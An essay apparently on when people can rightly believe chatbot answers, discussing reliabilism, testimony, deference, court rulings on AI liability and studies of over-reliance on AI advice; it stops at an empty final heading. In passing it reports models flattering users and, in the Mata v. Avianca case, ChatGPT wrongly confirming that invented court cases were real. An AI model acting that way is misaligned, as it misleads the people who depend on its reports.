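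Consistency isn't enough, though. A model that answers from its training text would keep giving the same dose if a regulator lowered the limit tomorrow. Web search can fix this, but then the answer depends on which pages the search finds and whether the model reports them correctly.

Abstention probably does more for safety. Pritchard notes that skydivers carry a second parachute in case the first fails. Similarly, a model that declines to answer whenever it would otherwise have to guess leaves the user with no belief instead of a false one. If models learned to do this dependably, Pritchard's third premise would be much weaker, and the paper explicitly leaves open that future AI could be trustworthy. The leading model on AA-Omniscience still attempts most of the questions it can't answer.

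### The case for reliability alone

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In Schneider's example, you can know there is an espresso cup in your hand because your eyes work well, even if you have no idea how vision works. The view easily explains how small children can know things, and it doesn't require a source to have beliefs or to care about anything. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) reports that the philosopher Billy Wheeler has applied reliabilism to machines. On this theory, people can get justified beliefs from a machine's output, but only if the machine is reliable.

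Reliabilists have a strong reply to Pritchard, who accepts that reliability might generally ensure safety, with exceptions only in some cases. Suppose testers asked a model for the doses of common drugs 100,000 times, in many different wordings, and it made one mistake. It is hard to see why its next correct answer would be luck. A theory on which the woman doesn't know the dose in this case, but would know it if she had asked a tired pharmacist with a worse record, seems to favour the pharmacist for having good intentions.

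Reliabilists have to say how reliable a process must be to give knowledge, and they face the generality problem just as Pritchard does. The lottery is also a problem for them, because reasoning from the odds is about as reliable as a method can be, yet it doesn't seem to give knowledge. They may have to add that the process must be connected to the particular fact, as a newspaper's report of the result is.

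Chatbots don't automatically meet reliabilism's standard either. Schneider argues that they fall short because they hallucinate, tell users what they want to hear and reproduce biases in their training data. She was writing about the models of September 2024, and says that any verdict should depend on the system. But a source's flaws don't show that it is unreliable unless we also know how often they lead to wrong answers on the kind of question being asked.

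Schneider thinks chatbots also fail on the rival view, *internalism*, which holds that believers must be aware of whatever justifies their belief. Following a suggestion by Steven Gubka, she says users, or experts they have reason to trust, would need to know how the model generated its answer, what its reasons were based on, how to trace an error, and that nobody had tampered with it. Ordinary users can't establish these things, and experts find it hard.

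However, this standard would also rule out much of what we learn from people. The woman doesn't know how the pharmacist's memory produced the dose. She only knows that pharmacists have training and a licence, which is the sort of reason Hardwig thought a layperson could rely on. Good test results for a model on similar questions would give her a comparable reason to believe its answer.

### What checking adds

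Pritchard's argument applies only to someone whose sole basis for a belief is that a chatbot produced it. A person who stays alert to hallucinations and checks the answer can have a safe belief, and so can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help. If the woman confirms the dose in the leaflet, she knows it. The leaflet alone would have been enough here, but with less familiar questions people can use a chatbot to find out what to look for.

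Even an imperfect check can help a lot, as Iizuka shows with a simple calculation. Suppose a chatbot's answers are true 60% of the time, and a user correctly judges 90% of them to be true or false and ignores those that seem false. Out of 100 answers, the user accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones. So 54 of the user's 58 new beliefs are true, or 93%. In general, if the chatbot is right with probability *a* and the user judges correctly with probability *b*, the share of true beliefs is

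*ab* / (*ab* + (1 - *a*)(1 - *b*)).

The result depends heavily on the user. If *b* is 50%, no better than tossing a coin, only 60% of the accepted answers are true, the same as for the chatbot itself, and the user has rejected half of the true ones. Iizuka says that we don't yet know how well people can tell true answers from false ones when using AI, and that they may do it worse if they treat the program as a person. Pritchard would also require more than a high percentage of true beliefs, since a user with 93% true beliefs could still easily be wrong about any one of them.

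### Witness, instrument or something else?

Philosophers set different conditions for learning from people and for learning from instruments, so it matters which of these a chatbot resembles. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three common reasons for denying that a chatbot can give testimony: it doesn't intend to tell anyone anything, nobody can hold it responsible for what it says, and people can rely on it but can't trust it in the way they trust a person, who could betray them.

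Freiman quotes a broader definition of testimony from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. An act of communication counts as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, or if someone can reasonably take it to do so. This covers diaries that the writer never meant anyone to read. It would seem to cover chatbots too, but Lackey restricts testimony to persons.

Lackey's best-known example is a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because it is her job, but believes none of it. Lackey uses the case to argue that people can learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it herself, as long as what she says is reliable. Pritchard agrees that the pupils should rely on the lessons, but thinks the teacher isn't trustworthy as a person, because they would feel betrayed if they found out that she didn't believe what she taught. If the pupils do gain knowledge,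 a model's lack of beliefs can't by itself prevent users from gaining it. An important difference is that the teacher knows what biologists think, so she would probably notice a misprint in the textbook, while a model may repeat it.

Perhaps the pupils are learning from the biologists, and the teacher only passes on what the biologists found. A model could likewise pass on what people have written. This is plausible when a chatbot quotes a hospital's web page. But as Freiman points out, when a phone reads out a text message from someone's brother, the brother decided what to write. Nobody decides what a chatbot will write, and its answers sometimes include claims that no person has ever made.

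If we treat a chatbot as an instrument, we can set aside questions about its mind. Iizuka describes Ernest Sosa's view that an instrument must be reliable and that its user needs a good reason to think so, such as past success or other people's reports. Iizuka amends this view, arguing that an instrument's output must be stable but need not be true. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is useful to someone who knows about it. Similarly, ChatGPT often mistranslated the philosophical term "defeat" as a Japanese word for losing, but readers who knew this could substitute the right word.

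Iizuka concludes that the classification depends on the user, who treats a chatbot as a testifier by taking its answer at face value and as an instrument by correcting for its tendencies. Chatbots are better suited than people to being treated as instruments, because millions of users can compare notes on the same one and test it with odd questions without bothering anyone. But a company can replace the model at any time, and the new one may have different tendencies. The woman, who knows nothing about how chatbots tend to go wrong on drug doses, can only take the figure at face value.

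Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", for cases where an output states or implies a claim, an AI generated it without any person's direct involvement, and receiving it feels similar to hearing it from a human. This describes chatbots fairly, but it doesn't help us decide when to believe them. By Freiman's definition, a person gains knowledge through AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the claim is true. Taken literally, this means that someone who believes a chatbot's lucky guess at a birthday knows the birthday. To exclude such cases, we would have to add a requirement of reliability or safety, which raises the dispute between Pritchard and the reliabilists again.

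### Who answers for what a machine says?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that even a very reliable machine can't assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take responsibility for it. The speaker must be ready to give reasons for the claim, accept what follows from it and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave doesn't really mean it, and neither does a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" at red things. The testimony gap, on their account, is that a machine's output can justify a belief only if some person vouches for it, and is otherwise "evidentially worthless".

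"Worthless" seems too strong. Brandom himself allows that we can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady also accept that someone who has watched a machine's output over time can form beliefs from it, although that person is then responsible for those beliefs. They suggest that we rarely notice the gap because someone has already vouched for most of the machines we use. But they think vouching can only "plaster over" the gap, since a community may always discover that it was irresponsible to accept a machine's output.

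It is less clear who vouches for a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker typically warns that it can make mistakes. Courts have so far reached different conclusions about whether companies are responsible anyway.

Two publishing companies sued Google in Munich over the AI summaries it shows above search results. Someone had searched for one publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and accused the business of dubious practices, partly by linking it to unrelated firms. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

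The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because it evaluated the search results in new words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Here the model clearly did more than pass on what people had written. The judges reasoned that the publishers could not sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never published, so limiting Google's responsibility to obvious violations would leave a gap in the publishers' protection. The judges also thought Google could check its summaries against their sources, which partly answers Sparrow and Flenady's worry that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they can't verify.

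Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement isn't excused just because readers can check it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. It also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the summary, which didn't express anyone's conviction. The court still held Google responsible for the statement. Connor reported that Google planned to appeal.

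Another German court, in Hamm, held a medical practice liable for false statements by the chatbot on its website. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

American courts have been less clear. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after the radio host Mark Walters sued over false claims that ChatGPT had made about him. The judge held that OpenAI's extensive warnings ruled out "actual malice", which in American defamation law means that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, according to *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations*. In Munich, users' awareness of AI's mistakes didn't protect Google, but the German order did not depend on fault. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*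 (Tedone, 2026) adds that the only person who received the claims about Walters concluded they were false. In July 2026, a judge in Delaware allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation claim over Google's former chatbot Bard (Claims Journal, 2026), but did not decide whether Google was liable.

The case closest to the woman's situation comes from China, where a user named Liang sued over a chatbot's false answer. When Liang challenged it, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the answer was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang did so and lost. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* quotes the court's view that AI "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent", so the promise was not a binding offer. The judgment, from January 2026, is final. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou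 AI hallucination case* describes the courts' approach as fault-based.

Legal responsibility can't make an answer true, but it gives a company a reason to take the kind of care against errors that makes a newspaper's lottery results safe. Under a rule based on fault, a company that has taken reasonable care may owe nothing to a user who believed a wrong answer. If the woman relies on the chatbot alone, she may then be the only one vouching for the dose, whereas if she reads the leaflet, she can hold the drug's manufacturer to the dose printed there.

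## When should you defer to a model over your own view or an expert's?

So far, the woman has had no view of her own about the dose. But people often ask a chatbot about something on which they already have an opinion or a doctor has given one. If the chatbot disagrees, they have to decide whose answer to adopt. *Deference* means adopting a source's view because it is the source's view. Philosophers disagree about whether a model is the kind of source that can deserve it.

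### Can a model be an authority?

An *epistemic authority* is someone who is much better placed than you to find out the truth about a subject. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which adds that the authority must be able and prepared to help you, and that you must correctly believe this. Authority in this sense is relative, so a nurse may be an authority on drug doses to a patient but not to a pharmacist. An expert, by contrast, has to know more than most people in the community.

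On the standard view, an authority knows or understands far more than a novice does. If knowledge and understanding require beliefs, and models have none, then models can't be authorities. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), the philosopher Rico Hauswald pointed out that people nevertheless relate to models much as novices relate to human authorities. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald considered three options: deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the standard view. He chose the third. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. This is appropriate if the outputs are reliably related to the truth.

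Mizrahi argues that models don't deserve the respect we owe to authorities, because they are "bullshit machines" that produce text without concern for its truth, and because nobody can hold them accountable for their outputs. The second objection is close to Sparrow and Flenady's argument about the testimony gap. The title of Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?", points to a gap in the first objection, since a thermometer is reliable even though it has no concern for truth.

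In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that AI systems can't be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But they think a person who has learned to use an AI system well can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI alone only "weak authority" in certain contexts. On their view, the woman should defer to a pharmacist who uses a model well rather than to the model alone.

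If someone only wants to know the standard dose of paracetamol, the source's understanding doesn't seem to matter as long as the source is reliable. Understanding matters more when they have asked the wrong question. A pharmacist who understands how paracetamol causes harm might ask whether they are also taking a cold remedy, since many contain paracetamol. A chatbot might mention this too, and the warning would be just as useful whether or not the model understood it.

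### Should its answer replace your reasons?

If a model really is an authority on some subject, *preemptionism* holds that you should set your own reasons aside and believe what it tells you. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends this view for human authorities. The main argument for it is about track records. If a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will sometimes lead you to reject a right answer, and over many questions you'll do worse than if you had followed the source.

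Lange thinks this is a mistake, and that the usual objections to preemptionism are stronger when the authority is an AI system. An authority may not have considered everything a layperson knows, and a model's good record may lead users to assume that it has. People can also grow up trusting the wrong authorities, and preemptionism gives them no way to correct this, since it tells them to set aside the reasons that might have made them suspicious. Lange argues that this problem is worse with AI because it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt. Chatbots now sometimes do, although they still give many wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained diagnosis no longer has grounds she can examine for her conclusion.

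Lange's alternative is a *total evidence* view, on which you add the model's answer to your own reasons. Lange turns this into a rule: defer to a model that is an authority unless

- the question lies outside the area in which people have tested it,
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors,
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees, or
- you have reasons of your own that it probably hasn't considered.

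Probably none of these exceptions applies to the standard dose of paracetamol. At least two apply to the operation, because the woman knows things about her father that she hasn't told the chatbot, and few tests of chatbots cover a decision like this one. A third applies if the surgeon and the chatbot disagree.

When no exception applies, though, following either Lange's rule or preemptionism means believing the model. Some preemptionists also accept that evidence against a source can cancel its authority. So the two views may seem almost the same.

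### What the numbers show

Consider a set of yes-or-no questions on which a user is right 70% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time. Assume that their errors are independent, so the user is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong, and that neither is better at recognising a "yes" than a "no". On 100 questions, we should expect these results:

- Both are right on 63 (0.7 × 0.9).
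- Both are wrong on 3 (0.3 × 0.1).
- Only the model is right on 27 (0.3 × 0.9).
- Only the user is right on 7 (0.7 × 0.1).

The user and the model agree on 66 questions, and their shared answer is right on 63 (95%). They disagree on the other 34, and the model is right on 27 (79%). The user should therefore go with the model even when they disagree, as both views recommend. But a preemptionist who ignores her own opinion will be 90% confident in every answer, which is too low when she agrees with the model and too high when she doesn't.

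The difference matters when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses five, and the user can skip a question for zero. If she always follows the model, she gets 90 right and 10 wrong and scores 40 points. If she follows it only when its answer matches hers and skips the rest, she gets 63 right and 3 wrong and scores 48. In real life, skipping a question might mean phoning the pharmacist, so disagreeing with a model can be a good reason to check even if the model is probably right.

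The same method works with more than two opinions, and is easiest with odds. The model's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the user's 70% is 7 to 3. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely at the start and the errors are independent, we can multiply the odds. When the model disagrees with the user, the odds in the model's favour are 9/1 × 3/7, or 27 to 7, which is 79% again. Now suppose a pharmacist who is also right 90% of the time agrees with the user. The pharmacist's and the model's odds cancel out, leaving the user's own opinion, which has a 70% chance of being right. Hardwig's advice was to suspend belief when the best experts disagree, but if the user has to act, her own view is better than chance.

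### When errors overlap or you know more

People and models often make the same mistakes, for instance when a popular myth appears in both the user's reading and the model's training text. In the table, the user is still right 70% of the time and the model 90%, but how often both are wrong varies.

| Both wrong | They agree | Model right when they agree | Model right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
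| 3% (independent errors) | 66% | 95% | 79% |
| 7.5% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% (the user shares all the model's errors) | 80% | 87.5% | 100% |

In the middle row, the user agrees with the model 75% of the time whether the model is right or wrong. Her opinion is therefore no evidence for or against its answer, and the preemptionist's 90% is exactly right. In the bottom row, she is wrong whenever the model is, so whenever they disagree, she is the one who is wrong.

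A user can also create false agreement by telling a sycophantic model what she thinks before she asks, because it may repeat her view. She would do better to settle on her own answer first and then ask without revealing it.

Evidence the model doesn't have can reverse the result. Suppose the model tells the woman that the standard maximum dose is fine for her father, and that it is right about such questions 90% of the time. She then finds a clinic letter about his liver that she hadn't mentioned. If a letter like this is 20 times as likely when the standard dose is wrong for a patient as when it is right, the probability that the model is correct falls from 90% to 31% (the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:20). She could also type in what the letter says and ask again, as Lange suggests. But the new answer would already take the letter into account, so she shouldn't adjust for the letter again.

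### Checking a source you know little about

These calculations require a figure for the model's reliability on the specific question, and users rarely have one. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots undermine each of the methods people usually use to decide whether to believe something they read online. Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, so it is unclear how well the argument applies to chatbots that search the web and cite sources.

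One method is to consider the source's reputation. Magnus thinks that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only what people write, not the world they write about. If the chatbot links to a hospital's page, the woman can still partly use this method by judging the hospital's reputation. Magnus asks why someone who consults traditional sources would also need the chatbot. One answer is that the chatbot found the page for her.

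People also look for signs that a writer knows the subject, such as the correct use of technical terms. Like fluency, these signs are weaker evidence of knowledge in a model than in a person. Citations don't solve this problem and may make it worse, because until someone opens the links, they are only another feature of expert style. In a study by Magesh and colleagues, three legal research tools gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of queries, although they were designed to draw on legal sources. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, explain why such errors can be hard to catch. A lawyer can reject an invented case as soon as a search fails to find it. But to discover that a real case doesn't support the claim, the lawyer has to read it, work out whether the passage is part of the ruling or only a remark, and check that it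 is still good law. Fan and colleagues' results on research questions suggest that the problem isn't limited to law.

Another method is to ask whether a claim is plausible. Magnus accepts that this can expose some errors. For example, ChatGPT once attributed the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, an error you can spot from the name alone. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept a claim if the chatbot doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions. Current models sometimes do, by hedging or declining to answer, but not consistently enough for a confident tone to be strong evidence that a claim is true.

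You can also test a source on something you already know. Magnus calls this "calibration", though the word here doesn't mean the match between confidence and accuracy. The test works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where yours does. It is less reliable with a model, whose answers can vary widely in quality even on related topics. When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it replied that it had no information. When Magnus asked first about a related, much-discussed argument, its answer could be quite good, but it then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. Models are still uneven in this way, and some solve logic puzzles but miscount mugs. Published tests on the kind of question you want answered are a better guide than a few questions of your own.

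Finally, people look for a second source. Magnus argues that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. This seems too pessimistic, since asking again can expose errors that a model makes only sometimes. But it won't expose an error that a model makes every time, or one that several models share, whereas the leaflet could.

Magnus concludes that you shouldn't trust a chatbot unless you have a reason you can explain clearly. Good results on similar questions would count, as would a link you have opened and read.

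### When nobody can check the answer in time

The woman can't learn from a leaflet whether her father should have the operation. She has to decide before she knows the outcome, and she'll never find out what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

Karnatak and colleagues propose three conditions for what they call warranted reliance. The system must make its limits clear in a way that users can act on, and must not drop its warnings when users push back. Users must be able to inspect and challenge the basis of an answer. The system must also not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. It must meet all three conditions to a degree that suits the situation, and doing well on one can't make up for failing another.

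They ran no new experiment but applied these conditions to published cases. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered that they were, so it failed twice to state its limits. They also used IatroBench, a 2026 test by Gringras that bears mainly on the third condition. In 22 clinical scenarios, Gringras presented the same facts once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. Across five models, the physician's version got more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a medication, while a patient was told only to seek professional help. The woman may therefore get a vaguer answer about the operation than the surgeon would, and she may mistake the vagueness for caution.

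The three conditions may not all be necessary. If a model gives better answers to doctors than to patients, that is unfair to patients, but a doctor may still have good grounds for relying on the answer she gets. And most patients can't inspect a surgeon's evidence either, as Hardwig pointed out. Karnatak and colleagues can reply that the required level of access depends on the situation, but they don't specify how to set it.

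In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) offer a proposal that is easier to test. Drawing on philosophical work on safe belief, they ask how far a question can change before a model's recommendation does. They call the range over which a recommendation is supported its *epistemic warrant*. They start with a choice between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and then vary the question.

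| What the researchers change | Example | Rating if the recommendation flips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they repeat the question | The same words, ten more times | No warrant |
| The wording | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| The context, to a narrower one | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| The context, to a broader or related one | High-school students | Basic warrant |

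The rating depends on which flip comes first in this order, and a recommendation that never flips gets "strong warrant". Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models this way on 100 everyday and professional questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations got "no warrant" on 25 questions and "strong" on 36. Those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got "no warrant" on 81.

The researchers had no correct answers to compare the ratings against, so they looked for indirect evidence that the ratings mean something. They asked 63 people the same questions, about 21 per question, and found that people tended to agree more where a model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlations were moderate (0.37 to 0.59) for six of the models and weak for Llama 3.1 8B. On 40 further questions that experts had sorted into the four categories in advance, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings matched the experts' categories 60% of the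 time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Where the experts had a preferred option, every model recommended that option whenever the rating was above "no warrant".

The ratings also revealed inconsistency that the models' stated confidence did not. When asked whether an artist should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, two models gave their confidence as 100%, but their answers changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

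However, agreement among people is weak evidence of correctness. The participants split roughly 64 to 36 on whether coal or solar power does more environmental damage for the same amount of energy, although the evidence strongly favours one answer. A model with a consistent bias would also pass every test, so a changed answer is more informative than a pass. Vardi and Sedoc warn that a "stubborn" model might earn strong warrant for everything.

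The woman could try a rough version of this with the operation by asking again in a new chat, reversing the order of the options, and then adding details one at a time. If the recommendation changes when she adds that her father dreads another long stay in hospital, she knows to discuss that with him and the surgeon. If it stays the same whatever she writes about his wishes, she has reason to distrust it, because it should depend on what he wants.

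## Can people tell a good answer from a bad one?

Most people who ask a chatbot a question probably read the answer and decide whether it sounds right, without rewording the question and asking again. In two of the experiments below, people who judged answers this way could tell right ones from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

### What a reader can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version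 of GPT-4o. They deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

A model's confidence here is the probability it assigns internally to its answer, which users don't normally see. We can compare it with readers' confidence by picking one right answer and one wrong answer at random and checking how often confidence is higher for the right one. Chance would give 50%. The models' confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher only 59% to 60% of the time. The explanations therefore left out much of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were likely to be right.

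Readers of the multiple-choice answers were also too confident overall, which is a separate problem from failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 55% of the time, someone who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right is well calibrated but can't tell which answers to check.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. If a chatbot gave the woman three paragraphs on how the liver breaks down paracetamol, she would probably feel surer of the dose even if it was wrong.

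People who saw multiple-choice questions also chose their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. These participants would therefore have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer, even though it was wrong about half the time. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, and experts might well have done better. The models are also old, and current models' explanations may be easier or harder to judge.

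### Following an assistant that is often wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled whether the assistant's answers were right. They ran three studies, with 1,372 participants in total, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

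In the first study, 359 people solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. About two-thirds of them could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They then followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

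People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers overall (77% versus 65%), and getting more wrong advice did not significantly lower their confidence.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. Their data can't fully separate the two, because they count anyone who consulted the assistant and followed its wrong answer as having surrendered, even someone who thought hard about the puzzle and made the same mistake. The 80% figure also overstates how often the advice changed people's answers. People without the assistant got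 more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the tempting answer would probably have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

In the second study, half of the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who consulted the assistant at least twice, people under time pressure answered correctly 71% of the time when the assistant was right and 12% of the time when it was wrong. Without time pressure, the figures were 80% and 20%.

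### How good does an assistant have to be?

Whether access to an assistant helps overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose it is right with probability *r*, and that access adds 25 points to people's accuracy when it is right and takes away 15 when it is wrong. Access then helps on average if

25*r* > 15(1 - *r*).

This simplifies to 40*r* > 15, so the assistant has to be right more than 37.5% of the time. In the first study it was right about half the time, and people with access to it did better overall, at about 51% compared with 46%.

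The calculation assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same however reliable the assistant is, but people who get used to a good assistant may check it less. If they followed it on every question, they would be as accurate as the assistant, so it would have to be right more than 46% of the time for them to beat their unaided score. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, so it wouldn't apply if a model's mistakes about medicines were more dangerous than a patient's own.

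The threshold also depends on how well people do alone. In Shaw and Nave's third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The table applies the same calculation to the unrounded results of the first and third studies.

| Participants | Right without AI | Right when AI is right | Right when AI is wrong | AI must be right more than |
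|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% of the time |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% of the time |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% of the time |

Payment and feedback made people much better at solving puzzles alone, so the assistant could raise their accuracy less and lower it more. With access to the assistant, they were 63% accurate overall, about the same as without it. The third study tested each person alone on one puzzle, so its thresholds are rough.

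Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational, because it may be best to defer to a system that is statistically better than you. Many current models far exceed these thresholds on the kinds of question they handle well. Someone who always follows such a model may therefore do better on average than someone who never asks. But they will also adopt nearly all of its errors, and feel more confident about them than they would have about their own.

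### When "I don't know" disappears

Shaw and Nave measured only whether people's answers were right or wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) also measured how often people declined to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could ask an AI model for advice. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time.

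In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask for advice declined 6%. In a repeat using advice recorded in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested whether money made a difference. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, much like the AI summaries above search results.

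| Study | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The share of right answers fell by about half or more, so the wrong advice must have led some people to abandon answers they would otherwise have got right. If it had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the share of right answers would have stayed the same. People in Study 2 also reported how confident they were. Without payment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with access to it.

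Financial stakes reduced the harm from using AI but did not eliminate it. In Study 3, people who stood to gain or lose money asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others. They answered correctly more often and declined to answer more often than the others, but did both far less often than people without AI. At the rates in the table, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

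Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Whether it was reasonable to follow the advice depends on what they could expect from an AI model, and someone whose usual chatbot is good at film questions had some reason to trust this one.

The researchers also tried three stronger models, which got most of the questions right. By the researchers' answer key, GPT-5.5 got five of the six right, so someone who copied its answers would have scored 83%, about three times what people scored without AI. None of the three models correctly identified the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The experiments therefore show how people behave when the advice is bad, but not how often a typical user gets bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether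 people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" if the advice were usually right. If they were, their reluctance would matter much less, because most of their extra answers would be correct.

### Overestimating your own work

People can also overestimate how well they did with a model's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, at least once for each problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. People in an earlier study solved an average of 9.5 of the same problems without help, so ChatGPT probably improved performance. ChatGPT alone solved 13.7, slightly more than the participants did with its help.

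The participants also guessed that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 problems on its own, about four more than it did. They may have overrated their own scores mainly because they overrated ChatGPT's. If so, telling them how well ChatGPT did on such problems might have corrected both estimates.

Participants' confidence in individual answers was a poor guide to which ones were wrong. On average, they rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. On the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, where 50% is chance, participants scored 62%, close to the 59% to 60% scored by people who only read a model's explanations.

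People who reported more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, although the correlation was weak (0.21). A second study with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI, found the same overall pattern even though the researchers paid participants for judging their performance accurately.

People also seem to underestimate how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 33% of tasks, but people used it on 47%. On easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved people time or effort. Someone who plans to ask a chatbot only hard questions may therefore also ask it easy ones, such as 27 + 56.

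### Lawyers and invented cases

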